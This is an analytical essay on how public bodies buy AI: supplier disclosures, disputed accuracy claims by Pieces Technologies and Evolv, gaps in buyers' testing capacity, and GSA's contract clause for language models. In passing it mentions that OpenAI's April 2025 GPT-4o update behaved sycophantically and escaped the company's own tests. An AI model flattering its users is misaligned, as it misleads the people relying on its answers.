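The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, mostly state and local, asks suppliers to complete an AI FactSheet. The form has 23 open questions on topics such as a system's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. In *Disclosure or Marketing*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 sheets that suppliers had submitted by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

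Two researchers scored the answers separately, then settled their disagreements. They used a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit. On performance, a supplier scores 1 if it says nothing about its testing or offers only reassurance, and 2 if it gives some information, such as a result without the method. To score 3, it must describe the method and results, who ran the tests, and when it tests again.

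Suppliers did best at explaining what their products were for, where 16 of the 39 sheets scored 3. On training data, 22 scored 1, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". On performance, 21 sheets reported no results, although 18 of them named a measure, such as accuracy or the share of words a transcription program gets wrong. The other sheets reported some result, but no sheet scored 3.

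One supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A city can't interpret that figure without knowing what questions the supplier asked and who marked the answers. None of the reported tests used a public dataset, so a city couldn't repeat the tests or compare two products on the same questions. A model may have memorised public questions, but an undescribed private test is worse for a buyer. When asked about performance, some suppliers cited business benefits, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which doesn't show whether the reports were correct.

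The suppliers gave several reasons for saying so little. Anything they write to a public body may become public under freedom of information laws, and competitors can read it. One said of its methods, "that's our edge". Others had built their products on models such as GPT-4 and couldn't get details of the training data from the developer. Suppliers also worried about legal risk. Many treated the sheet as advertising, understandably, since the coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry where customers may first see a product.

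These reasons explain suppliers' silence about methods and training data better than they explain the missing test results. A company can publish an error rate without revealing how it wrote its prompts, and it can test its own product even if another company trained the underlying model. In theory, suppliers with accurate systems should want to publish their results. Suppose accuracy is spread evenly from 50 to 100 per cent, and buyers assume that a silent supplier is average, at 75. Every supplier above 75 then gains by publishing its figure. The remaining suppliers average 62.5, so those above 62.5 publish too, and this continues until only the least accurate stay silent.

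Suppliers can keep withholding information if buyers don't treat silence as bad news. The coalition mainly checks that a sheet is complete, not that it is accurate, and many agencies lack the staff to interpret the answers. One supplier of an office chatbot reported 79.5 per cent on its measure of precision, against its own target of 90. The supplier of a similar product wrote that it "demonstrates high accuracy". The researchers gave the first supplier the higher score, but a busy official might well prefer the product with "high accuracy". If officials often choose that way, suppliers lose sales by being candid, much as sellers lose sales by testing in Akerlof's model. Kuehnert and colleagues didn't measure whether candid suppliers lose contracts, and one supplier told them that sharing more had brought it more opportunities with state and local governments.

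The study shows that readers often couldn't judge suppliers' claims, not that any claim was false. It may also understate what suppliers will tell a serious customer in private. Kuehnert and colleagues found the sheets useful for starting a conversation, and they advise agencies to follow up vague answers. But all these suppliers had volunteered to complete the form, and those who refused might have disclosed even less. British buyers describe similar problems. Participants in a March 2026 workshop judged suppliers' disclosures "largely inadequate", according to techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026). They also said that buyers rarely request model cards, the standard summaries of how a model was built and tested, because few buyers know how to read one.

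### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

A precise number can be as hard to interpret as "high accuracy". Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 per cent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which is the same figure. A hallucination is a statement that a model has made up.

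In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Pieces, whose software at least four major Texas hospitals were using. The office had investigated the company's accuracy figures, found them "likely inaccurate", and said they might have deceived hospitals about the products' safety. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully, and no court ruled on the dispute. The company told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and that the office's press release misrepresented the agreement.

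The rate could be true under one definition and badly misleading under another. Pieces had announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries of hospital stays. Imagine that a service of this size makes 1,000 severe errors, each in a different summary. It could report them in several ways:

| What the company counts | What it divides by | Errors per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 severe errors | 5.4 million summaries | 18.5 |
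| All 1,000 severe errors | 108 million statements, at 20 per summary | 0.93 |
| The 50 errors that harmed a patient | 5.4 million summaries | 0.93 |
| The 50 errors that reviewers found in a random 5 per cent of summaries | 5.4 million summaries | 0.93 |

Only the last calculation is wrong, because the company should divide by the 270,000 summaries that reviewers read. The others are legitimate if the company explains them. But a hospital that sees only "less than 1 per 100,000" will probably assume that the figure refers to summaries, and may expect a twentieth of the errors it will get. The word "hallucination" also doesn't cover dangerous omissions, such as leaving out a patient's penicillin allergy, because nothing in the summary is made up.

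By the zero-failure bound, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 in 100,000 contains one. At five minutes per summary, that would take 25,000 hours, or about a year's work for 14 people. If they found one error, they would need to read about 474,000 summaries in total. Pieces had enough summaries for such a review, since 300,000 is less than 6 per cent of 5.4 million, but it would be far too expensive for a single hospital.

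A hospital could more easily show that the claim was false than that it was true. Checking 1,000 summaries would take about 83 hours. If the hospital found no severe errors, it could conclude only that the rate was below 300 in 100,000, which is 300 times the advertised limit. But if the advertised rate were true, there would be only a 1 per cent chance of finding even one severe error. A single error would therefore be strong evidence against the claim, provided the hospital and the company meant the same thing by "severe".

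The agreement runs for five years, until 2029. Pieces said the Attorney General could rescind it on request after one year, so that option has been open since 2025.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Evolv Technologies, which makes the Evolv Express weapons scanner. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners, which use electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of what people are carrying as they walk through without emptying their pockets. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless objects and cut labour costs by 70 per cent compared with metal detectors.

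According to the complaint, in October 2022 a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. Officials made the scanner more sensitive, and false alarms rose to 50 per cent. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that this was double the earlier rate. The sepsis alarm's threshold involves the same trade-off. A supplier might therefore have evidence that its scanner finds nearly all weapons at one setting and ignores most laptops and water bottles at another, but a school needs it to do both at the same setting.

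Evolv had also advertised a test report by what it called a "fully independent third party", a centre for the security of sports venues. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the complaint's second charge, that Evolv had helped to design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. If so, a school that sensibly looked for outside evidence would have found a report that Evolv had shaped.

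Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order of 5 December 2024, which forms part of the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars the company from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed or labour costs unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them. Some schools also gained the right to cancel their contracts. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* carries the company's statement that the FTC had challenged its past marketing, not the core efficacy of its products, and that it had always encouraged customers to run independent tests.

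New York City tested weapons scanners at 20 subway stations over 30 days in the summer of 2024. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports police figures of 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans (4.29 per cent), with 12 knives and no guns found. The police declined to say whether the knives were illegal or were tools that passengers may carry. Even if all 12 count as weapons, only 12 of the 130 alerts, about one in eleven, were correct. At the trial's false-alarm rate, scanning a million passengers would produce about 43,000 false alarms.

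The trial found no guns, which is weak evidence about how well the scanner works, although critics called the trial a failure because of it. If one passenger in 5,000 carried a gun, even a perfect scanner would have had a 58 per cent chance of finding none in 2,749 scans. People with guns could also have refused the search or used another entrance. Nobody knows how many weapons the scanner missed, because nobody knows how many passed through it. The police could have estimated the miss rate by sending plain-clothes officers through with concealed weapons. If the scanner had caught them 300 times out of 300, its miss rate for those weapons, carried in those ways, would probably be below 1 per cent. The police also didn't publish how long each scan took or how many officers the scanners needed, so nobody can use the trial to check the claim about labour costs either.

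The false alarm rates of 4.29 per cent on the subway and 50 per cent at the school could both be right, because students carry laptops and ring binders and the school had turned up the sensitivity. A school that relied on the subway figure would badly underestimate how many bags its staff would have to search.

The dispute did little visible harm to Evolv's sales. The company reported that only five of the 65 school customers with the right to cancel asked to do so; those five had 24 scanners, worth about $445,000 a year. Revenue in 2025 was $145.9 million, up 40 per cent, according to Quartr's *Evolv Technologies (EVLV) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports that the company added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026.

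Perhaps most customers are satisfied because the scanners work well enough for them. Utah's Granite School District told KSL that the scanners had been an "effective deterrent" and that fewer weapons were coming onto its campuses. But a school sees every false alarm and almost never learns of a miss, because a student whose knife goes undetected has no reason to report it. If the district counts weapons by what its scanners find, missing more of them would also lower the count. Granite paid $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for staff to run the machines, so over the lease it will spend more than three times as much on staff as on scanners.

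The figure of five cancellations is also less reassuring than it looks. The order excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before signing, bought 15 or more scanners, or deployed extra ones after the first 45 days, so the 65 customers were among those with the least experience of the product before committing to it.

### Reputation, warranties and liability

Akerlof recognised that markets can limit the damage from information asymmetry, for example through guarantees and brand names. A company that wants to sell to the same hospitals for twenty years has a lot to lose if they catch it exaggerating. Some of the suppliers in earlier sections behaved as this argument predicts. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. After outside researchers criticised its sepsis model, Epic built a better one, and the company's figures for the new model agreed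 with independent tests.

Warranties can help even when a supplier has no reputation yet. Suppose the suppliers of permit software promise to pay a city $100,000 if the product exceeds an agreed error rate in its first year. A good product has a 5 per cent chance of doing so and a bad one has an 80 per cent chance. With this promise, a city will pay $95,000. The suppliers' average profits, in thousands of dollars, are

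good: 95 − 70 − 0.05 × 100 = 20
bad: 95 − 10 − 0.80 × 100 = 5.

A bad supplier could earn 10 by selling its product at its true value without a warranty, so it has no reason to copy the good supplier's warranty. The city can then recognise a good product by its warranty, without inspecting or testing anything before it buys.

Suppose the city can notice and prove only one failure in five. The bad supplier's expected payment drops from 80 to 16, and its profit from offering the warranty rises to 69. It will then offer the same warranty as the good supplier, and the city can no longer use the warranty to tell them apart. In theory the city could fix this by demanding a payment of $500,000. But three of the nine supplier-side people Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed worked for firms of ten people or fewer, and a firm that small might close down before it could pay.

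The same reasoning applies to reputation and lawsuits. A supplier's expected loss from a bad product is roughly

f × v × a × c,

where *f* is the chance that the product fails, *v* the chance that someone notices, *a* the chance that they can show the supplier was responsible, and *c* what this then costs the supplier. If *v*, *a* or *c* is close to zero, even a supplier with a very bad product has little to fear.

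When a driverless taxi fails badly, the failure is fairly likely to be noticed and blamed on the company, and the penalty is fairly high. A serious crash on a public road is hard to hide, there is no human driver to blame, and the company may lose its permission to operate. But a claimant whose benefit is wrongly refused by an agency's AI system may never appeal, and a doctor may not notice that an AI-written summary has left out an allergy.

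Responsibility is also harder to establish when people work with the system. If a doctor signs a faulty summary, the hospital may blame the doctor. Some suppliers in the FactSheet study described themselves as integrators of other companies' models, or stressed that performance depended on the customer's data and instructions. They may well be right, but if a city's chatbot performs badly, the supplier could blame the model's developer, and the developer could blame the way the supplier used the model.

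Evolv's case shows how little a regulator's action can cost a supplier. The lost school contracts came to about 0.3 per cent of its revenue in 2025. The FTC's order let schools stop future payments but gave them no refunds. Ferguson explains that the Supreme Court has ruled that the legal power the agency was using doesn't cover money for past harm. Another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, supported the complaint but opposed even the right to cancel (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2024). Investors, who had sued Evolv for overstating what its scanners could do, did better than schools. KTMC's *Evolv Technologies Holdings, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action* lists a $15 million settlement. That is a substantial sum for a company of this size, and the prospect of paying it again may make Evolv more careful about its claims.

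The law sometimes limits a supplier's liability on purpose. In June 2026 Evolv's eXpedite bag scanner joined the Evolv Express on the federal list of designated anti-terrorism technologies, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026). Designation caps what a seller can owe in lawsuits that follow a terrorist attack. Congress introduced the cap because companies might otherwise refuse to sell such products. The government reviews evidence that a product works before designating it, so a stadium that buys the scanner benefits from some outside scrutiny. But the cap also removes part of the supplier's financial reason to prevent the rare failure that would matter most.

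## What buyers lack to test for themselves

The last premise of the argument from opacity is that buyers lack the means to close the gap in evidence themselves. To run its own tests, a buyer needs people who can design them, data that resemble its own cases, access to the system, a contract that allows testing, and time. A shortage of any one can prevent a useful test. But these shortages depend on the buyer's circumstances and are not fixed properties of machine learning, so the premise can be true of only some buyers, and a change of budget can make it false for a buyer it once described.

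### Thirteen federal purchases

GAO gives the fullest recent account in its audit of April 2026, which examined 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government. The auditors analysed 44 contracts and agreements and also interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce. Officials at all five organisations reported difficulties in the same six areas:

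| Challenge area | An example from the audit |
|---|---|
| Access to experts | A Veterans Affairs team struggled to set criteria for comparing bids |
| Rights to data and intellectual property | FEMA lacked the rights to share its damage model's outputs with state partners |
| Slow purchasing procedures | Veterans Affairs leaders said a contract can take two years to award |
| Requirements and contract terms | Veterans Affairs' standard contract language on AI was out of date |
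| Early testing and continuous evaluation | Officials couldn't easily tell which test methods suited such varied systems |
| Price and overall cost | The Army rejected a licence for targeting software at about $300,000 per vehicle per year |

GAO chose the purchases for their variety, so the audit doesn't show how common each problem is. It also relies heavily on interviews, and officials may find it easier to mention a shortage of experts than a bad decision.

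Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, told the auditors that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. Such tests may never exist, because software that assesses benefit claims and software that aims a vehicle's gun share no task on which anyone could compare them. Each buyer therefore has to work out what to measure and what result is good enough, which is mainly a job for experts.

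### People who can design a test

The Veterans Affairs team in the table was buying software to help assess benefit claims. Its officials told GAO they needed technical experts when choosing a supplier, not just afterwards. The federal cybersecurity agency, which was buying software to detect unusual network activity, had trouble getting access to data scientists and fell behind with the purchase.

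Written guidance can't fully replace such people. Zick and colleagues compare a procurement checklist to a pilot's, which reminds a pilot what to check but doesn't enable anyone else to fly the plane. They imagine a supplier of software that decides who should be vaccinated first. The supplier reports the age, gender and race of the patients in its training data, and an official confirms that these match the local population. An expert would also ask how many patients had weakened immune systems. Some governments set up expert units to help other agencies with such questions. In 2024 these units could keep up because they saw only a few AI purchases a year, but federal use of AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2024.

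Cities have similar difficulties. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. (The guide by Eslami and colleagues draws on the same interviews.) One privacy specialist said her department asked suppliers for a model's R-squared, which measures how much of the variation in outcomes the model accounts for, but didn't know what value would be good. Another city bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the supplier.

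The researchers found these cities through professional contacts, and large cities were over-represented. The small towns they missed probably have even fewer experts. Since then, the study of suppliers' FactSheets and the British workshop of March 2026 have similarly found that agencies now have better questions to ask but often have nobody who can interpret the answers.

Buyers also lose expertise they have already paid for. The Department of Veterans Affairs ordered SoKat, suicide-risk software meant to alert crisis responders, under a custom contract with a single supplier. Officials retired it in January 2023. Their decision counts against the premise, since the department managed to judge an AI product and reject it. But nobody recorded the lessons, so colleagues buying similar software couldn't learn from them.

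None of the four agencies that made the 13 purchases required staff to record the lessons they learned. Officials told GAO they had each had to work out how to buy AI on their own. The agencies have accepted GAO's recommendation to collect lessons systematically, which costs little compared with hiring more data scientists.

### Data from the buyer's own cases

Buyers can usually test a system on records of their past cases, but a small buyer may not have enough of them. Suppose a town receives 200 applications for building permits a year and wants to show that a program misjudges fewer than 1 in 100. By the zero-failure bound, the program must judge 300 past applications without error, and the town takes 18 months to receive that many. If 5 per cent of applications concern historic buildings, which have their own rules, the town would need 30 years to collect 300 of those. A city with 20,000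 applications a year and the same share of historic buildings would collect 300 in less than four months.

Three of the employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed described suppliers that refused to give cities data the suppliers had collected on residents or city staff. Cities also lacked standard public test sets for their kinds of work, so they had no ready substitute for that data.

Records from before a system's introduction are especially valuable, because the system can change later records. Zick and colleagues give the example of a hospital alert system, where the data change once doctors start responding to the alerts. Suppose a doctor treats a patient early because of a sepsis alert and the patient never develops sepsis. The alert was useful, but a later test on those records would count it as a false alarm. A hospital that collects its test data only after installation may be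 unable to tell such cases from real mistakes.

### Access and the right to test

Johnson and colleagues found that cities often had to buy a product before they could try it, because they had to sign a contract to get past the supplier's paywall. Cities often didn't renegotiate afterwards. Once harms came to light, three employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. Another city was struggling to reach its supplier when it discovered that its contract allowed only five phone calls for support.

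Suppliers also refused requests that would have revealed little about how their models worked, such as a request for accuracy figures for separate demographic groups. A refusal is useful information if the buyer can act on it. When a supplier told one IT director that basic performance information was "proprietary", she cancelled the purchase, because her city required an AI review and gave her the authority to say no. In other cities, the staff who reviewed AI couldn't block a purchase, and many products went ahead even though their suppliers hadn't met the cities' standards.

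Many purchases involve no negotiation. City staff can often pay for cheap software with a purchasing card, accept a free product or join another government's contract, and they usually get the supplier's existing terms. Rules that exempt small purchases use price to judge risk, but price is often a poor guide to it. Zick and colleagues describe a city that hired a company to film parking in a central square and analyse the footage with AI. The neighbourhood had a history of excessive policing, but the project cost too little to go through the full purchasing process.

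FEMA had a similar problem with Planning Assistance for Resilient Communities, a generative AI tool that helped write local plans for reducing damage from disasters. According to GAO, officials couldn't negotiate a new contract in time to meet their deadlines, so they used an existing one. This limited the AI terms they could add, and they couldn't require the supplier to test and improve the planning features after the award. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026. GAO doesn't say why, so the missing tests may have had nothing to do with it.

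GSA acquired one chatbot it had not requested when the supplier added it to a program for tracking building maintenance. GSA had set no requirement for a chatbot, so it had nothing to verify. The agency could still have tested whether the chatbot helped its staff, but someone would first have had to decide what it was for.

FEMA's case also shows how a buyer short of time can end up with too few rights, because it takes the contract that is available and may find out only later what that contract doesn't allow.

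### Military deadlines

Armed forces are under particular pressure to buy quickly. On 9 January 2026 the US Secretary of War (formerly Secretary of Defense) told the department in a memorandum to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Goussac and Boulanin cite this as an example of the drive to buy faster, which they trace to rivalry between the United States and China, recent wars and industry lobbying. The pressure has continued, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on plans for a new command that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had proposed only two months earlier.

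In August 2023, the US Department of Defense launched the Replicator initiative to buy several thousand autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in battle, within 18 to 24 months. Purchases on this scale usually take several years, so the department used agreements that fall outside the normal federal purchasing rules to save time. It said that Replicator would still follow Directive 3000.09 and the department's ethical principles, but Goussac and Boulanin find it unclear how officials could apply that guidance on such a short schedule.

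Whether testing fits the schedule depends on how reliable the systems must be. Suppose a test range can manage five realistic drone flights a day. Showing that a drone fails less than once in 100 flights takes 300 flights without a failure, or 60 working days, which fits into 18 months. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 flights takes 3,000 flights without a failure, or 600 working days, which is more than there are in two years. Four ranges could finish in 150 days, so a buyer can shorten the testing by paying for more ranges. But if the supplier changes the software after 200 flights, the testers have to decide how many of those flights still count.

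Ukraine has gone further by letting military units choose their own equipment. Brave1, a state initiative that began in April 2023, runs an online marketplace where units can directly buy more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones and surveillance systems. This helps with testing because a unit at the front knows how the enemy jams its drones and will soon find out whether a new model withstands the jamming. But the unit probably has no laboratory, and too few flights of any one model to detect a rare failure. Products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review before they reach the marketplace, but Goussac and Boulanin found few details of how the review works.

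### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The American armed forces have had an independent check on their testing since 1983, when Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Failures such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam had exposed poor testing. The office oversees how the services test weapons of all kinds, with or without AI, in realistic conditions. It reports to the secretary of defense and Congress.

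In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid delivery of good weapons. In his memorandum, he estimated that the reorganization would save more than $300 million a year.

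The size of the cut is uncertain. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists authorised civilian posts by unit, and these add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. In an August 2026 letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), two members of Congress also cite GAO but give the starting figure as 126. The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 weapon programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The office lost its contractors, and even on the lower starting figure it went from about three programmes per civilian post to nearly four.

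According to GAO findings quoted in the letter, the reorganisation left some staff overseeing programmes in fields they didn't know, and for about two months they lacked access to a central collection of test data managed by a contractor. GAO warned of a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". GAO's summary also credits the reorganisation with streamlining some processes.

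Some of the programmes being bought fastest get the least oversight. The Pentagon has a fast-track purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on this route in February 2026, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. The letter quotes a concern in GAO's report that the armed services might be using the route to avoid operational testing. The services buying the other programmes may still have tested them, but without the same independent check.

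The office has regained some posts since the first cuts, but outsiders can see less of its work. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the office had missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing. By the end of July it had taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website. Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes the demands from Congress for an explanation. Allied governments considering the same weapons could also have used those reports.

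Congress may reverse part of this. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which is not yet law, has a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports.

The premise that buyers lack the means to test fits the Pentagon poorly. The department had more capacity for independent testing than almost any other buyer, and its leaders chose to reduce that capacity. A later secretary could rebuild it, though replacing experienced testers would be harder than restoring their posts.

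### What waiting costs

Hegseth's concern about speed deserves a serious answer, because delay can kill people too. Suppose an army at war has a new robot for clearing mines, which would save ten soldiers' lives a month if it works. There is a 20 per cent chance that it has a serious fault, in which case it would save nobody and its mistakes would kill 50 people before anyone noticed. A three-month test would detect the fault 80 per cent of the time. On average, waiting for the test costs

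0.8 × 10 × 3 = 24 lives,

and the test prevents

0.2 × 0.8 × 50 = 8 deaths.

If these are the only choices, the army should use the robot at once. An army at peace might use the same robot to clear old training grounds, where it would save one life a year and the fault would kill five people. On average, waiting three months would lead to 0.2 deaths and the test would prevent 0.8, so the army should test first.

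The calculation leaves out who bears the risk. If the army skips the test, the danger moves from the people who made the decision to the soldiers who follow the robot and the farmers who later walk on the cleared land. They may never learn that nobody tested the robot. The army also needs some evidence for the figure of 20 per cent, and the best source is usually tests of earlier robots. An army that stops testing will gradually lose the ability to judge when it can reasonably skip a test.

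Testing can also start earlier rather than all happening at the end. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon revise its policies to involve testers in planning purchases and to require repeated rounds of testing. The department fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to the letter from Congress, it had not addressed any of them by August 2026.

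### Should buyers be testers at all?

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar who studies public procurement, thinks it is a mistake to expect public buyers to test complex or risky AI. In *Procuring AI is a risky activity*, an article for the Open Contracting Partnership, he compares AI with toys for schools. A school relies on safety standards, independent laboratories and certification marks instead of testing a toy's paint itself, and its teachers judge whether the toy suits the children. AI has no settled equivalent of those standards and laboratories, and Sanchez-Graells argues that buyers can't be expected to make up for their absence by acting as "(mini) AI safety institutes".

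He gives three reasons. Public buyers lack the technical skill, they don't have a regulator's position or powers, and if they try anyway they are likely to adopt standards and methods that suit the industry, because suppliers will be the ones offering them. His earlier article, *Procuring AI without understanding it*, cites a report by British regulators based on workshops with 23 suppliers and buyers in 2022. Some buyers couldn't tell that a product contained an algorithm, and some suppliers complained that competitors won contracts by quoting whichever performance measure looked best.

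Sanchez-Graells doesn't trust a private market in AI audits to solve this, since buyers would then have to judge the auditors. He proposes an independent public authority whose approval every public-sector AI project would need. The authority could relax this control for well-understood uses and for buyers that had proved their competence. Until such institutions exist, he wants governments to slow their adoption of AI.

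Johnson and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that government employees are best placed to do most of the work of overseeing AI because they know what residents and staff need. But seven of the 19 city employees thought that suppliers should be responsible for monitoring performance, while four described evaluating systems themselves. One of the four worked in a department that developed its own measures because the city's supplier of gunshot detectors provided neither performance results nor advice on how to measure performance. Another valued evaluating systems in-house because it prevented the supplier from reporting selectively and built the city's expertise.

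The main difficulty with Sanchez-Graells's proposal, which he raises himself, is that the risks of an AI system depend on its use. A laboratory, by contrast, can establish that a paint is safe without knowing which toy it will go on. The share of correct alerts from Epic's revised sepsis model, for example, varied between health systems, so no central authority could have certified one figure that was right for all of them. Only the hospitals had the patients' records and knew how many alerts their nurses could handle.

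A central authority could have examined how Epic's original model defined sepsis, since the definition was the same for every customer. Suppose it takes 2,000 hours to examine a product's definitions, training data and code, and 60 hours to test it on one hospital's records. If 500 hospitals each did both, the work would take 1.03 million hours. If an authority did the examination once and each hospital ran only the local test, it would take 32,000 hours.

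The dispute is therefore partly about two different jobs, and Sanchez-Graells is much more persuasive about the shared one. His proposal also covers buyers that can't run even the local test. A small hospital may have nobody with 60 hours to spend on it, or nobody who would know what to do with the results. The authority could test the system for the hospital, if the hospital shared its records, or refuse permission to use the system until someone had tested it.

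## Ways to buy with incomplete evidence

A buyer can sometimes manage with less evidence about a model by giving the model less power to do harm. For example, a shop that isn't sure how well its customer-service agent handles refunds can set its payment system to reject any refund over $50 and to stop after 200 refunds a day. The agent then can't pay out more than $10,000 a day, however badly it behaves. An engineer can verify those limits in ordinary code without knowing anything about the model. The second premise of the argument from opacity leaves out this kind of confidence, because it allows only for inspecting the system, testing it or taking the supplier's word. A buyer can also get better evidence, usually starting with the contract.

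### A contract clause for language models

Many buyers have no right to test a product once it is running, or to hear about changes to it. The GSA has written both rights into a standard clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, which became mandatory in its new tenders on 19 October 2026. For now the clause is a "class deviation", an agency policy that applies until the GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. The general rules in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) allow officials to add such a change to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning the supplier gets something in return. Agencies with older contracts may therefore have to bargain for these rights.

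The final clause covers chatbots, agents, document tools and similar products in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" in general. That draft would have protected an agency that buys a system to classify aerial photographs, as FEMA did, but the final clause protects it only if the product also contains a language model.

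Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and Zava describe five provisions that matter most for safety and reliability:

| Subject | What the clause provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its users receive it | The supplier owes only "best efforts" to provide the tools |
| Harmful changes | The supplier must report them within seven days | The seven days start when the supplier identifies the change |
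| Successor models | The agency gets 30 days with a new major version, or 15 with a minor one, while the old model still runs | The supplier owes only "reasonable efforts" |
| Suspension | The government may stop using the model at any time | The agency needs another way to do the work |
| Decommissioning | The supplier is liable for costs if the government terminates for cause | Liability stops at 25 per cent of the order's value |

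The testing right is probably the most useful. It applies to the product with its real settings and system prompt, so the agency doesn't have to assume that a demonstration model behaves like the one its staff use. Zava recommends trying this right during a pilot, before the buyer depends on it. The first draft would also have let the government keep its test methods secret, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). Secrecy makes it harder for a supplier to tune a model to the test.

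The duty to report changes only helps with problems the supplier has noticed. It covers material changes that degrade performance or truthfulness, increase bias or weaken safeguards, and the supplier must describe the change, how it evaluated it and what harm it found. But OpenAI's own tests did not detect the sycophancy in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Under this clause, the seven-day reporting period would have started only once the company had recognised the problem, when the model was already in use. An agency therefore still has to repeat its own tests at intervals.

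Whether 30 days with a successor model is long enough depends on the size of the test. Thirty days is plenty for the housing office's 300 letters, but a buyer with 30,000 answers to check would need nine or ten people working full time for a major version, and nearly twenty for a minor one. If another company decides when to retire the model, the supplier only has to tell the buyer within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the replacement.

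For agents, the supplier must also provide a summary of the intermediate actions, sources and model choices that the system records. The summary could reveal that a service had sent some requests to a cheaper model. Zava quotes the clause's warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

The cap on decommissioning costs splits the risk between the supplier and the agency. If an agency cancels a $2 million order because the product fails, and switching to another system costs $800,000, the cap limits the supplier's share to $500,000 and the agency pays the other $300,000. A lower cap gives the supplier less financial reason to prevent failures, but without any cap a firm of ten people might not bid. At the end of a contract, the supplier must also delete custom developments such as fine-tuned parameters, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing.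 An agency that may have to reopen old decisions should consider directing the supplier to keep them, so that the model can be rerun.

### What suppliers objected to

Companies fought hardest over responsibility for models they don't control. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June 2026 draft applied to developers and integrators who might have no contract with the government. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how such a model works. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected instead on behalf of developers who publish their models' parameters, because these developers may never see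 any government data. PSC (2026), an association of contractors, also called the duties on these developers unworkable.

GSA conceded several points. Subcontractors now have duties only if they handle government data, and the main supplier must use best efforts in vetting them. These changes are reasonable, because a reseller can't promise that a developer will never alter its model. But they leave the agency's risk unchanged. If nobody in the supply chain can promise notice of changes, the agency should assume the model may change without warning and test it accordingly.

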